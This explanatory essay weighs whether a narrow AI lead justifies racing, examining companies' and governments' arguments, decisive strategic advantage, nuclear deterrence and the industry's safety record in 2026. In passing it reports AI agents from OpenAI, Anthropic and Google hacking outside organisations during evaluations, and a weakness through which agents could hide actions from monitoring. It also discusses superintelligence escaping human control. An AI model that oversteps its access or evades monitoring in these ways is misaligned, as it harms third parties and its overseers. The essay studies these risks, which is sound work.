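# Does a narrow lead at the AI frontier justify racing to build advanced AI first?

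## State the argument for being first and list its premises

A handful of companies in the United States and China build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Those systems and their developers make up the *frontier* of AI. The companies are working towards *advanced AI*, which matches or exceeds skilled people at most mental work. Many writers call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but they define it in different ways. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental work.

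Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has explained why it might matter who builds advanced AI first. In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, he imagined a new country of ten million people, all of them Nobel-level experts in any field. Whoever ran it would gain in science, economic output, intelligence work and defence. Developers also expect AI to do more of the work of building AI, so that each system helps to build a better successor. This *recursive self-improvement* could turn a small difference in ability into a large one.

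No one yet has a reliable way to make such systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers call this problem *alignment*. A bad enough failure would lead to *loss of control*, in which people could no longer correct or stop the systems they had built. *Concentration of power* is a separate danger, in which a small group gains control that others can no longer check. Making AI perfectly obedient would not prevent this, and may make it easier.

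A *lead* is the number of months a follower needs to reach what the leader has now. It can shrink even if the leader makes no mistakes, because a follower can steal a model or train its own on the outputs of the stronger one, a cheap way to catch up called *distillation*. A leader can also choose to use the time for safety work instead of further capability, which is called *spending the lead*. *Racing* means speeding up AI development to reach advanced AI before a rival, giving up some caution to do so. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping development. Some developers and governments argue that they must be at the front, even by a thin margin, because the leader decides what happens next and others would make worse decisions. Companies and governments make this argument in different forms.

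### The company version

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) is an early statement of the argument for being first. It opens with a forecast that very capable AI may arrive within a decade or so, because the computing power used in training has grown exponentially and more of it reliably produces more capable systems. Anthropic then observed that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well. Some of the worst problems might appear only in systems near human level, and some remedies, such as Constitutional AI (training a model against written principles), work only on large models. If large models are dangerous, convincing evidence of that will also have to come from large models. An organisation that wants to do useful safety research therefore has to develop such models itself rather than rent access to someone else's.

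This argument is that safety researchers need models close to the frontier to study, which is not a reason to be ahead of everyone else. Anthropic acknowledged in the same essay that research done for safety could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, while too much caution could leave careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. It reported that it trained the first Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and deployed it once the gap between it and the public state of the art had narrowed. It also said that competitive races could lead companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy systems. The company wrote that if safety turned out to be close to unsolvable, its job would be to warn others and help halt development.

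By January 2026 the emphasis had moved from access to large models, the basis of the 2023 case, to position at the frontier. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values the company wants its models to have, describes a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, the world is better off with safety-focused developers at the frontier than with less careful ones there. A premise of this bet is that if one developer gives up its place, another will take it. The company adds that commercial success pays for frontier research and brings influence over policy and industry norms.

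Anthropic weighs taking part only against abstaining, which leaves out the option of taking part more slowly. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* also concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably approach advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, so the company presents its strategy as the best available in a bad situation. It is then fair to ask how bad the situation is and how far the company's own conduct contributes to it.

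One careful company is supposed to improve the rest through what Amodei calls a *race to the top*, in which competition leads developers to copy each other's safety practices, rather than a *race to the bottom*, in which they cut safety to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when a company publishes a safety technique or adopts a responsible practice, recruits choose that company because of it, and rivals that lost those recruits take an interest in the practice. He says he asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down exactly why. That is his own account of hiring conversations, and the record of what other developers then adopted is a better test of the mechanism.

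### The national version

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, released a book-length manuscript called *Situational Awareness*. Lawfare noted that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund built on the same thesis. The *Summary of Situational Awareness* argues that AGI will speed up AI research so much that vastly superhuman systems will follow about a year later. Those systems will then speed up every branch of science and technology, giving their owner what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a superiority large enough to dominate all rivals. China is still in contention, and if it got there first, a stable totalitarian regime over the whole world might follow. The manuscript's chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* therefore concludes that the United States must win.

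Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", made global dominance in AI its primary goal. Its reasoning is that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* quotes this reasoning and rejects it. When a reporter asked President Trump in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins", as reported in Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026).

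The most detailed recent statement of the argument is *2028* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic. It argues that the political system in which the most capable AI first appears will shape the rules for everyone. Anthropic writes that authoritarian rule has always depended on human enforcers, and that powerful AI may remove that limit. Its military example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without help. If a Chinese developer had built an equivalent first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of it. Anthropic asks for tighter controls on chip sales to China, measures against distillation and support for American AI exports. These policies would also help Anthropic compete with Chinese developers. Its reasoning may still be right, but its commercial interest is a reason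 to check it as carefully as a government's.

Winning means different things in these sources. For Aschenbrenner it means reaching superintelligence first. In the Action Plan it means having the largest ecosystem, which is closer to market share. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it implies a finish line after which one side has conclusively won, and describes a continuing contest instead. A narrow lead matters much more if there is a finish line than if the contest goes on for decades.

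Not all of them defend a narrow lead, either. Anthropic wants the United States to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 and treats a neck-and-neck race as one of the dangers. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls for a "healthy lead" that leaves some margin for error. But according to AI Law Wiki's reading, he also holds that a lead of even months could bring an overwhelming military advantage. He relies on the lead both to beat the rival and to make the technology safe, and a lead long enough for one may not be long enough for the other.

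### Taking part, staying ahead and racing

People who make this argument often switch between three claims without distinguishing them: that a careful actor should work at the frontier, that it should stay ahead, and that it should race.

Taking part means building systems at or near the frontier. A developer a few months behind the leader still does this, and still has large models to study and customers to influence. Staying ahead depends on relative position, so a leader can do it by moving faster or by holding the follower back. Most of what Anthropic proposes in its 2028 paper would hold the follower back. If China's developers get fewer chips and can no longer copy American models, the American lead grows even if no American company skips any tests. China may react to such measures, which is a different kind of drawback. Racing is a choice about speed and caution, so a developer can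 race and still be behind, or have a comfortable lead and no need to race.

Trump's answer in September conflated two of these premises. He gave the United States' lead as a reason not to slow down. But a lead could just as easily allow the country to slow down, depending on how long the lead is and what the rival does.

Amodei's position shows how hard it is to keep the claims apart in practice. In the autumn of 2026 he called for the industry to slow the growth of capabilities. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a dilemma: not building AI forgoes its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. In his November essay he wrote that the race to the top means showing that responsible practice is possible and using market pressure to spread it. He denied that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe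 AI. In the same essay he wrote that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. He also acknowledged that a company that is ahead does more to raise other companies' standards, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes this as an admission that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and so draws others into both races. That goes further than Amodei, who concedes an effect on the field but not an intention to race. Mowshowitz's other point, which is harder to answer, concerns a footnote in which Amodei says that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. If so, wanting to spread good practice is a reason to be near the front but only a weak reason to be first.

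The two statements from November don't formally contradict each other, because the denial concerns other companies and the prohibition concerns states. But the American lead over China is the lead of whichever American company is furthest ahead, and a company can't develop AI at one pace against its American rivals and another against China. It can act on both statements as long as the lead is wide enough to allow some slowing, or as long as export controls, which Amodei wants to keep, hold China back. If the gap closed, it could act on only one of them.

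### The six premises

The full argument for racing rests on six premises. "We" means whoever is making the argument, which is a careful company in one version and a democratic government in the other.

1. Somebody will build advanced AI, whoever abstains.
2. The leader controls what follows.
3. We would use that control better than the rival would.
4. Even a thin lead is long enough to use.
5. Racing removes more risk than it adds.
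6. No other course does as well.

Premise 1 is that one developer's refusal would neither prevent advanced AI nor delay it for long. If it were false, the careful developer could refuse to build and would have no unsafe rival to forestall. The premise looks solid as a claim about a single company, since several companies in two countries are already at work and others would take the customers of any that left. But people often stretch it into the claim that joint restraint is impossible too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did so in September 2026 when he said that the United States could not pause because the Chinese would not, as Axios reported. That is a prediction about how a rival would respond to an offer, and the fact that one company can't stop AI by abstaining alone is no evidence for it. Amodei's views show that someone can accept the premise without ruling out joint restraint.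 Earlier in 2026 he described even a substantial slowdown as untenable. By the autumn he was proposing one, while still calling a stop or a pause infeasible and undesirable.

Premise 2 has a strong form, in which the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and can dictate terms, and a weak form, in which it gets to shape standards and norms. The weak form is much easier to believe but supports much less, because few people would accept a higher chance of catastrophe for influence over standards. Anthropic's 2028 paper relies on the weak form and accepts that China could make up for less capable models by putting them to use faster across its economy and security services. If so, the leader in capability might not control what follows. If being first brought only prestige and a few months of extra sales, there would be little reason to sacrifice anything for it.

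Premise 3 makes the argument a comparison between two particular actors. If both would use the control equally well, or equally badly, it would not be worth taking risks to settle which of them had it. For the national version of the argument, Anthropic cites safety practice. Only three of thirteen top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found that a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique (a way of phrasing requests to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American reference models. The gap is large, even allowing for possible bias in a US body's test of a Chinese model. But a model's refusal rate is poor evidence of what a government would do with a decisive advantage.

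*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, challenges the political side of the comparison, objecting that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and does not show that it threatens others. It notes that Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from the Party's AI. The objection carries weight against talk of a Chinese world regime, but less against Anthropic's claim that China's exports of surveillance technology already help autocrats elsewhere. Amodei also gives a reason to question who "we" refers to in the premise. In January 2026 he wrote that the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments is AI companies themselves, which have the data centres, the expertise and in some cases daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users (quoted in Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

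A narrow lead casts doubt on premise 4 in particular. Suppose a developer reaches advanced AI six weeks before its rival, and the rival arrives before the winner has finished testing or decided anything. The winner has accepted the downsides of racing for almost no benefit. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used it to advance alignment. Anthropic's May paper put the American lead at "at least several months", with the caveat that such estimates are uncertain. On those figures, the present lead would probably cover only part of that year or two, even if the leader spent all of it on safety.

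Premise 5 weighs two risks against each other. Racing lowers the chance that the rival gets there first, but raises the chance that whoever does get there has built something it cannot control. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asserted the premise when he said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted by Homeland Security Newswire. People closer to the technology doubt it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Axios reported both statements. Their employers benefit when their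 products seem immensely powerful, which is a reason to give the statements somewhat less weight, but neither one supports going faster.

The earlier premises also depend on this one, because a leader controls what happens next only if it controls its own AI. If racing ends in a loss of control, neither the leader's good intentions nor the rival's bad record makes a difference.

The argument needs premise 6 because racing could be better than abstaining but worse than another option. A developer might stay near the front while moving more carefully. Governments might lengthen the lead by restricting chips, or try to agree on limits with the rival. Amodei accepts much of premises 1 to 3 in their national form but still proposes pacing, so he evidently rejects premise 6. According to the Associated Press, Trump responded to such proposals by saying that winning would itself help deal with the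 risks. If that were true, the alternatives would be much less appealing, but he assumes that the winner will have time to spare and its systems under control.

### How far premises 1 to 3 go

Suppose a reader grants premises 1 to 3: advanced AI is coming, the leader will control what follows, and we would use that control better than the rival. The reader then has good reason to want us ahead, other things being equal, and to keep a careful developer at the frontier. But the reader still has no basis for judging how much we should sacrifice to achieve this.

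A company that has finished training a new model and planned two months of safety testing can do all the testing and perhaps fall level with its rival, or cut the testing to two weeks and stay in front. Premises 1 to 3 are equally true either way, so they support being in the business but not cutting the tests. To choose, the company would also have to know whether it could use the six weeks it gained (premise 4), whether cutting the tests adds more danger than being in front removes (premise 5), and whether a third option, such as an agreement that both companies test for two months, would be better than both (premise 6).

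The case for taking part does not need all three premises. The 2023 research argument does not depend on the leader controlling anything, and Amodei writes in a footnote that good practice can spread from a company in second place. But the case does require that the good done by taking part outweigh the harm of speeding up the field, a trade-off Anthropic acknowledged in 2023.

After saying that the Chinese would not pause, Bessent added that if they pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". This covers premise 1 in its stretched form and a strong version of premise 2, and he assumed premise 3 without stating it. From there he directly concluded that the United States cannot pause.

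## Ask what a country would control if it got there first

Bessent's remark that nothing else matters if China pulls ahead makes sense only if the first country to build advanced AI can dominate the others. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) sets the same standard, defining a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". Russia and the United States can each destroy the other today, but neither dominates. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination may take far more than the power to threaten destruction, since the winner might also have to be safe from any present or future attack.

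The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) observe in *Against racing to AGI* that losing the race would be much less frightening if AI fell short of this standard, because the losers could still resist the winner and might eventually catch up.

### From a lead to domination

The route to domination has four steps, and each needs something different to go right.

1. *The leader's AI speeds up its AI research.* AI has to do a large share of the research, and the work must not stall for want of chips or time to run experiments.
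2. *The gap widens.* Rivals must not get the same speed-up soon afterwards or copy the leader's systems.
3. *The leader turns better AI into wealth and weapons.* It needs factories, electricity and armed forces that can use what the AI designs, and it needs them before its rivals catch up.
4. *Rivals can no longer resist.* The leader has to be able to disarm nuclear-armed rivals or shield itself from them, and its government has to be willing to try.

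The leader also has to keep control of its own AI throughout. Even without that condition, someone who gives each of the four steps a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should give the whole route about a 24% chance.

### Whether self-improvement widens a lead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI progress as a series of capability levels. People who want to race seem to assume that, at some level, AI would let a country dominate any rival one level behind. The two philosophers find it at least as plausible that domination requires a much larger gap, such as level 30 against level 15. If so, a country a few months ahead would need some way to widen its lead before it could dominate its rivals.

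The usual answer is recursive self-improvement, and a simple calculation shows why it is a serious one. Suppose the leader is three months ahead. If capability is measured in months of progress at today's speed, the gap is three units. The leader then reaches a level at which AI makes research ten times faster. By the time the follower reaches that level three months later, the leader has made another thirty months' worth of progress, so the gap has grown to thirty units. The follower then speeds up too, but stays three months behind.

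The lead in time has not changed, but the difference in what the two countries can do has grown tenfold. As long as both follow the same path, the gap in capability is roughly the lead in months multiplied by the speed of progress. Knowing that a country is only a few months behind therefore doesn't settle how much the lead matters. If progress instead slowed to half of today's speed, a three-month lead would amount to only one and a half units.

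The factor of ten is an assumption, though some researchers take similar speeds seriously. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. More than half gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. These are opinions about something nobody has seen, and they concern technology in general rather than AI research.

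Speed of this kind matters most if it arrives suddenly. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed this in the comments on *Superintelligence 7* by KatjaGrace (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but without rapid change he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He noted that even a 10,000-fold rise in productivity would give a project with a billion-dollar budget only a modest fraction of world output. A country starts from a much better position. One with a quarter of world output would only need to triple it to match everyone else combined, if the others' output did not grow.

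They would probably keep improving. KatjaGrace pointed out in the same discussion that until an AI project does most of the work of improving its own systems, most of its progress comes from the rest of the world, so the rest of the world is probably improving about as fast. Returns may also diminish. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner that each addition of computing power and data improves AI by less than the one before, which makes catching up easier than pushing ahead. AI that finds better training methods might avoid this problem, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether those discoveries would also become harder to make.

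The evidence from 2026 concerns the start of self-reinforcing AI progress. Rendall and colleagues write that its early stages are arguably already visible, because AI coding agents now have a crucial role in AI engineering. They cite PostTrainBench, which tests whether AI agents can carry out post-training, the later stage of training that refines a model's behaviour. Coding agents that save engineers time support the idea that AI can speed up AI research. But followers can use them too, and if both sides get the same help at the same time, neither gains on the other.

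Better evidence for a widening lead would be that a developer's unreleased systems sped up its research much more than public systems sped up its rivals' research. Anthropic's decision in April to give Mythos Preview only to selected partners shows that a developer can keep a strong model to itself for a while, but not how much research time the developer gained by doing so.

### Theft and imitation

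The calculation assumed that the follower had to do its own research. If it stole the leader's model after two months, the gap, by then 21 units, would fall close to zero. The leader would still have its chips, its staff and any methods the follower had failed to steal, but it could no longer count on having the better system.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think theft by a well-resourced state is likely to succeed. They cite a framework with five security levels, of which only the highest can withstand such a state's top-priority operations. People who study the question generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and a few months of quick fixes would not bring them to level 4 or 5. This may change, since AI could help defenders find and repair weaknesses. A thief also needs the skill to run and improve a stolen model. Distillation is less ambitious than theft, but it can still remove much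 of a lead.

The legal scholar Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that AI capabilities spread too fast for any lead to last. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Those figures come from the 2025 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, so they describe an earlier generation of models, and test scores don't measure how many months one country is ahead. But they show that a follower could close much of a measured gap quickly while research still moved at roughly human speed. Whether a follower could do so while AI systems were rapidly improving themselves depends heavily on whether it could steal the leader's technology.

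### Factories, electricity and armies

A country whose AI designs a superb drone still has to turn that design into an air force. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon describes what that involves. Someone has to build factories and production lines, and then the armed forces have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the new weapon. The people involved want different things and know things that others do not. Fearon thinks better AI would remove only some of these obstacles, because many are political.

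The same goes for electricity. Brundage notes in another chapter of the Perry World House volume that training clusters already use so much of it that outsiders can observe their consumption. Drone factories and larger data centres would need more, and a better-designed power station still has to be built. Drawing on work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the weapons that matter, and that robotics has progressed slowly. So factories may not be able to make those weapons much faster for some time.

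None of this makes superiority impossible, but it takes time. If new weapons take two years to build and field, and the lead is six months, the follower will have equally good AI well before the leader's weapons are ready. The leader would then have to rely on an advantage in production, which a country can have without being first in AI.

Software is the exception, because it needs no factory. Fearon allows that a country could greatly strengthen its conventional forces, at least in the short run, if its AI could disable an enemy's military networks while finding every intrusion into its own, but he does not know whether that is realistic. This looks like the most plausible way for a short lead to bring a large military advantage, because it needs the least time between an idea and its use.

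### What nuclear-armed rivals could still do

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so whichever country led in AI would have to neutralise the other's arsenal before it could dictate terms. Fearon thinks advanced AI is unlikely to make that possible. He gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States. The United States has thousands more warheads, yet it cannot safely invade and has not managed to make the regime stop its weapons programme.

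To escape this situation, the leader would have to destroy nearly all of the rival's weapons in one strike or stop nearly all of those fired back. A strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. The rival could also add decoys and cut its command systems off from outside networks. Missile defence would be difficult too, because missiles can change course unpredictably and a bomb can arrive by sea or in smuggled cargo. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

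AI would help both the side searching for submarines and the side hiding them. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how AI could detect submarines from faint temperature changes or wakes in the water. It could also steer underwater drones that imitate a submarine and draw searchers away. Any advantage might be brief and hard to judge at the time, so acting on it would be dangerous.

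Rendall and colleagues object that people may be unable to set such limits. They suggest that guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. This is a fair objection to being certain that deterrents will hold, but it gives no particular reason to expect them to fail. A government that raced because of it would be accepting known dangers to pursue a capability nobody can describe.

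Fearon's argument also applies only to countries with nuclear weapons, which most countries lack. He accepts that AI could help its owner take territory from a non-nuclear opponent, or disputed territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. For instance, better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. So which country gets there first could matter a great deal to Taiwan, even if it gives no one control of the world.

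If rivals can still resist, coming second is also less of a disaster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice as a game between two countries, in which only the order of the payoffs matters. On the view they criticise, a country that races alone gets 4, one that holds back alone gets 0, and each gets 3 if both hold back. They cut the lone racer's payoff to 3 because domination is uncertain, but leave the other country's at 0. That seems inconsistent, because if the racer is less likely to dominate, its rival is less likely to be dominated. With the rival's payoff at 0, a country facing a racer does better to race too, since they give each country 1 if both race. If that payoff were above 1, the country would do better to hold back.

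### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States had sole possession of a revolutionary weapon, the atomic bomb, for a little over four years. It tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949.

Forecasts of how long the American nuclear monopoly would last varied widely. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, spoke of up to twenty years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, had warned in 1944 that another capable country could catch up in three or four. They were close to right, but more optimistic forecasts persisted. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. Spying had helped the Soviets, whose first bomb closely copied the Nagasaki design that Klaus Fuchs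 and others had passed to Moscow.

Japan surrendered within days of the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though historians disagree about how much the Soviet declaration of war that week contributed. The US nuclear monopoly may also have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe while most American troops were going home, but it is hard to show that Moscow would otherwise have attacked.

More often, the American nuclear monopoly did not get Washington what it wanted. In 1946 Washington proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international body, and the Soviet Union refused. Communists took full control of Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union cut the land routes to West Berlin. Washington moved B-29 bombers to Britain, but an airlift lasting almost a year kept the city supplied until Moscow gave way. The monopoly also did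 not stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb.

While the United States had the only atomic bombs, people seriously discussed building up the arsenal and then threatening to use it, according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*. Readers in KatjaGrace's group disagreed about whether this would have worked. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and quickly making more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. The size of the arsenal supports the second reader's view. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in mid-1947 and about fifty a year later, too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union.

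This precedent is discouraging for a country with a narrow lead in AI. Four years is far longer than the several-month American lead that Anthropic claimed in May, and China, unlike the Soviet Union in those years, has nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

AI differs from the atomic bomb in some ways that favour the racing argument. AI may help to build its successor, which a bomb could not do. It could also produce goods, find secrets and persuade people, as well as destroy, which is a bomb's main use. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* says that advocates of a national AI project hope for complete domination, which nobody expects nuclear weapons to guarantee.

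Other differences make an AI lead harder to use. American and British aircraft detected the Soviet test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and even then some senior officials in Washington would not believe it. Modern War Institute notes that there is no comparable way to detect superintelligence, so neither side may know when one of them has reached it. The bomb's effects were immediate, whereas technologies with many uses, such as electricity, took years or decades to spread through economies. Governments built the first bombs in secret, while private companies lead in AI and some of them publish their models.

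### Controlling rivals and controlling the AI

A government with the most capable AI might not control it, because the AI could pursue aims of its own. In that case, no government would hold the advantage. Nuclear weapons did not pose this problem in 1945, since bombs have no aims and a government with enough bombs, bombers and obedient officers controlled its arsenal.

Rendall and colleagues put this in terms of international relations. States have no ruler above them, and one with a decisive advantage could make itself that ruler. A superintelligence that escaped human control could end up in that position instead. They point to cases in which AI systems have already broken rules meant to constrain them. In one, in 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, later investigated. The incident shows that a leading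 developer can fail to control systems much weaker than those the racing argument depends on, although agents that break rules during a test are a long way from a superintelligence that nobody can stop.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this point to answer the claim that self-improvement would give the leader a decisive advantage. They argue that even if rapid progress is likely, the leader gains from it only if it stays in control of its systems, which rapid progress makes harder. In the earlier calculation, a leader whose research runs ten times faster makes thirty months' worth of progress in three months. It has the same three months to find out whether its new systems still do what it intends. If it pauses research for two of those months to check, it makes only ten months' worth of progress before the follower reaches the same speed-up.

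## Check what careful companies changed by being at the frontier

A company that stops to check its systems gives up part of its lead. If the company version of the argument for being first is right, careful companies will accept that loss and rivals will then copy their caution. Amodei makes the stronger claim that Anthropic could make AI less dangerous overall than if the company had never existed, and he says its record, despite many mistakes, supports the strategy. We can't observe a world without Anthropic, but we can check what leading companies did, which promises they kept and what their rivals copied.

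### Which kinds of influence need first place

Companies near the frontier say their position lets them do better safety research, set practices that rivals copy, hire talented people, raise money and influence policy.

Developers don't have to be in first place to do safety research, because anyone near the front has models worth studying. Amodei says current models offer almost endless insight into what can go wrong. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone in a serious way.

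Anthropic argued in 2023 that careful researchers had to build large models themselves, but outsiders with good access can do some of their work. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review in 2026. AI agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Neither organisation builds frontier models, but both depend on a developer for access and can't decide how it trains its systems.

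Amodei says recruits also spread good practice by telling the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Mowshowitz likes this effect but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care. The effect depends on good people wanting to work at a company, which they may do even if it is second.

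Investors don't reserve their money for the leader either. At most one of Anthropic and OpenAI could have been in the lead in April 2026, but their valuations were about the same, with Anthropic's at $800 billion, as Desmarais (2026) reported in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*.

A strong model also doesn't guarantee that the government will listen to its developer. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted military use of its AI. The administration labelled the company a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using Claude, while OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War. Anthropic lost the government's business to its main rival, though Desmarais reports that some users left ChatGPT for Claude in protest. Altman said at the time that OpenAI's contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and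 kept people responsible for the use of force. If those limits hold in practice, OpenAI adopted part of Anthropic's position.

Being first matters most when a developer has a dangerous capability that nobody else has. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, this kept the model's abilities from the public only because no rival had released an equivalent. A company in second place can't hold back something the leader has already released. The leader's control lasts only as long as its lead, so a narrow lead leaves little time to decide what to do.

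### What rivals copied

The spread of company safety frameworks is the best evidence for the race to the top. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as models gained more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul the same month, sixteen companies, including one from China, promised to publish similar frameworks. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI published theirs in early 2025.

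The most successful case of rivals following Anthropic began while it was behind. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly stronger than any Claude model. It is also hard to tell how much credit Anthropic deserves, because the organisation now called METR had helped develop the idea, and the British and South Korean governments were pressing companies to publish safety policies.

The frameworks also had a gap. Altman said in September 2026 that companies had designed them mainly for releasing finished models and had paid less attention to what happens during development, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a policy focused on release could easily miss the danger. Altman said OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe enough, before any large reinforcement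 learning run likely to make a model much more capable. (In reinforcement learning, a model earns rewards for doing tasks well.) He hoped other companies would build on the idea, so OpenAI, like Anthropic, is trying to set an example.

Embedded evaluators are a more recent test. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training processes as well as its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Within days, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. By November, Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators, and the companies that signed a White House accord had endorsed similar steps.

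That was much faster than the spread of the 2023 frameworks. But OpenAI had already let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack in August, before Amodei made his proposal, and after the attack OpenAI had its own strong reason to reassure the public. Anthropic's example probably affected the form of OpenAI's pledge more than its willingness to accept outside scrutiny.

Companies also copied each other's openness about failures, but unevenly. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its AI had attacked Hugging Face. Nine days later, Anthropic said that a review of 141,000 evaluation runs had found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google disclosed only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked, that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google's delay suggests that one company's honesty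 did not put much pressure on the others.

Both leading companies now say that setting a voluntary example is not enough. Amodei wants governments to require other developers to match Anthropic's commitment. OpenAI argues that cautious companies would fall behind without shared rules, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Both companies are admitting that competition alone doesn't reliably spread caution, though Amodei could fairly answer that winning support for regulation was always part of the strategy.

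### Pauses and withheld releases in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed some of their work in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it held back | Length or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | Selected partners received it |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Restarted on 28 August |
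| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved over safety concerns |
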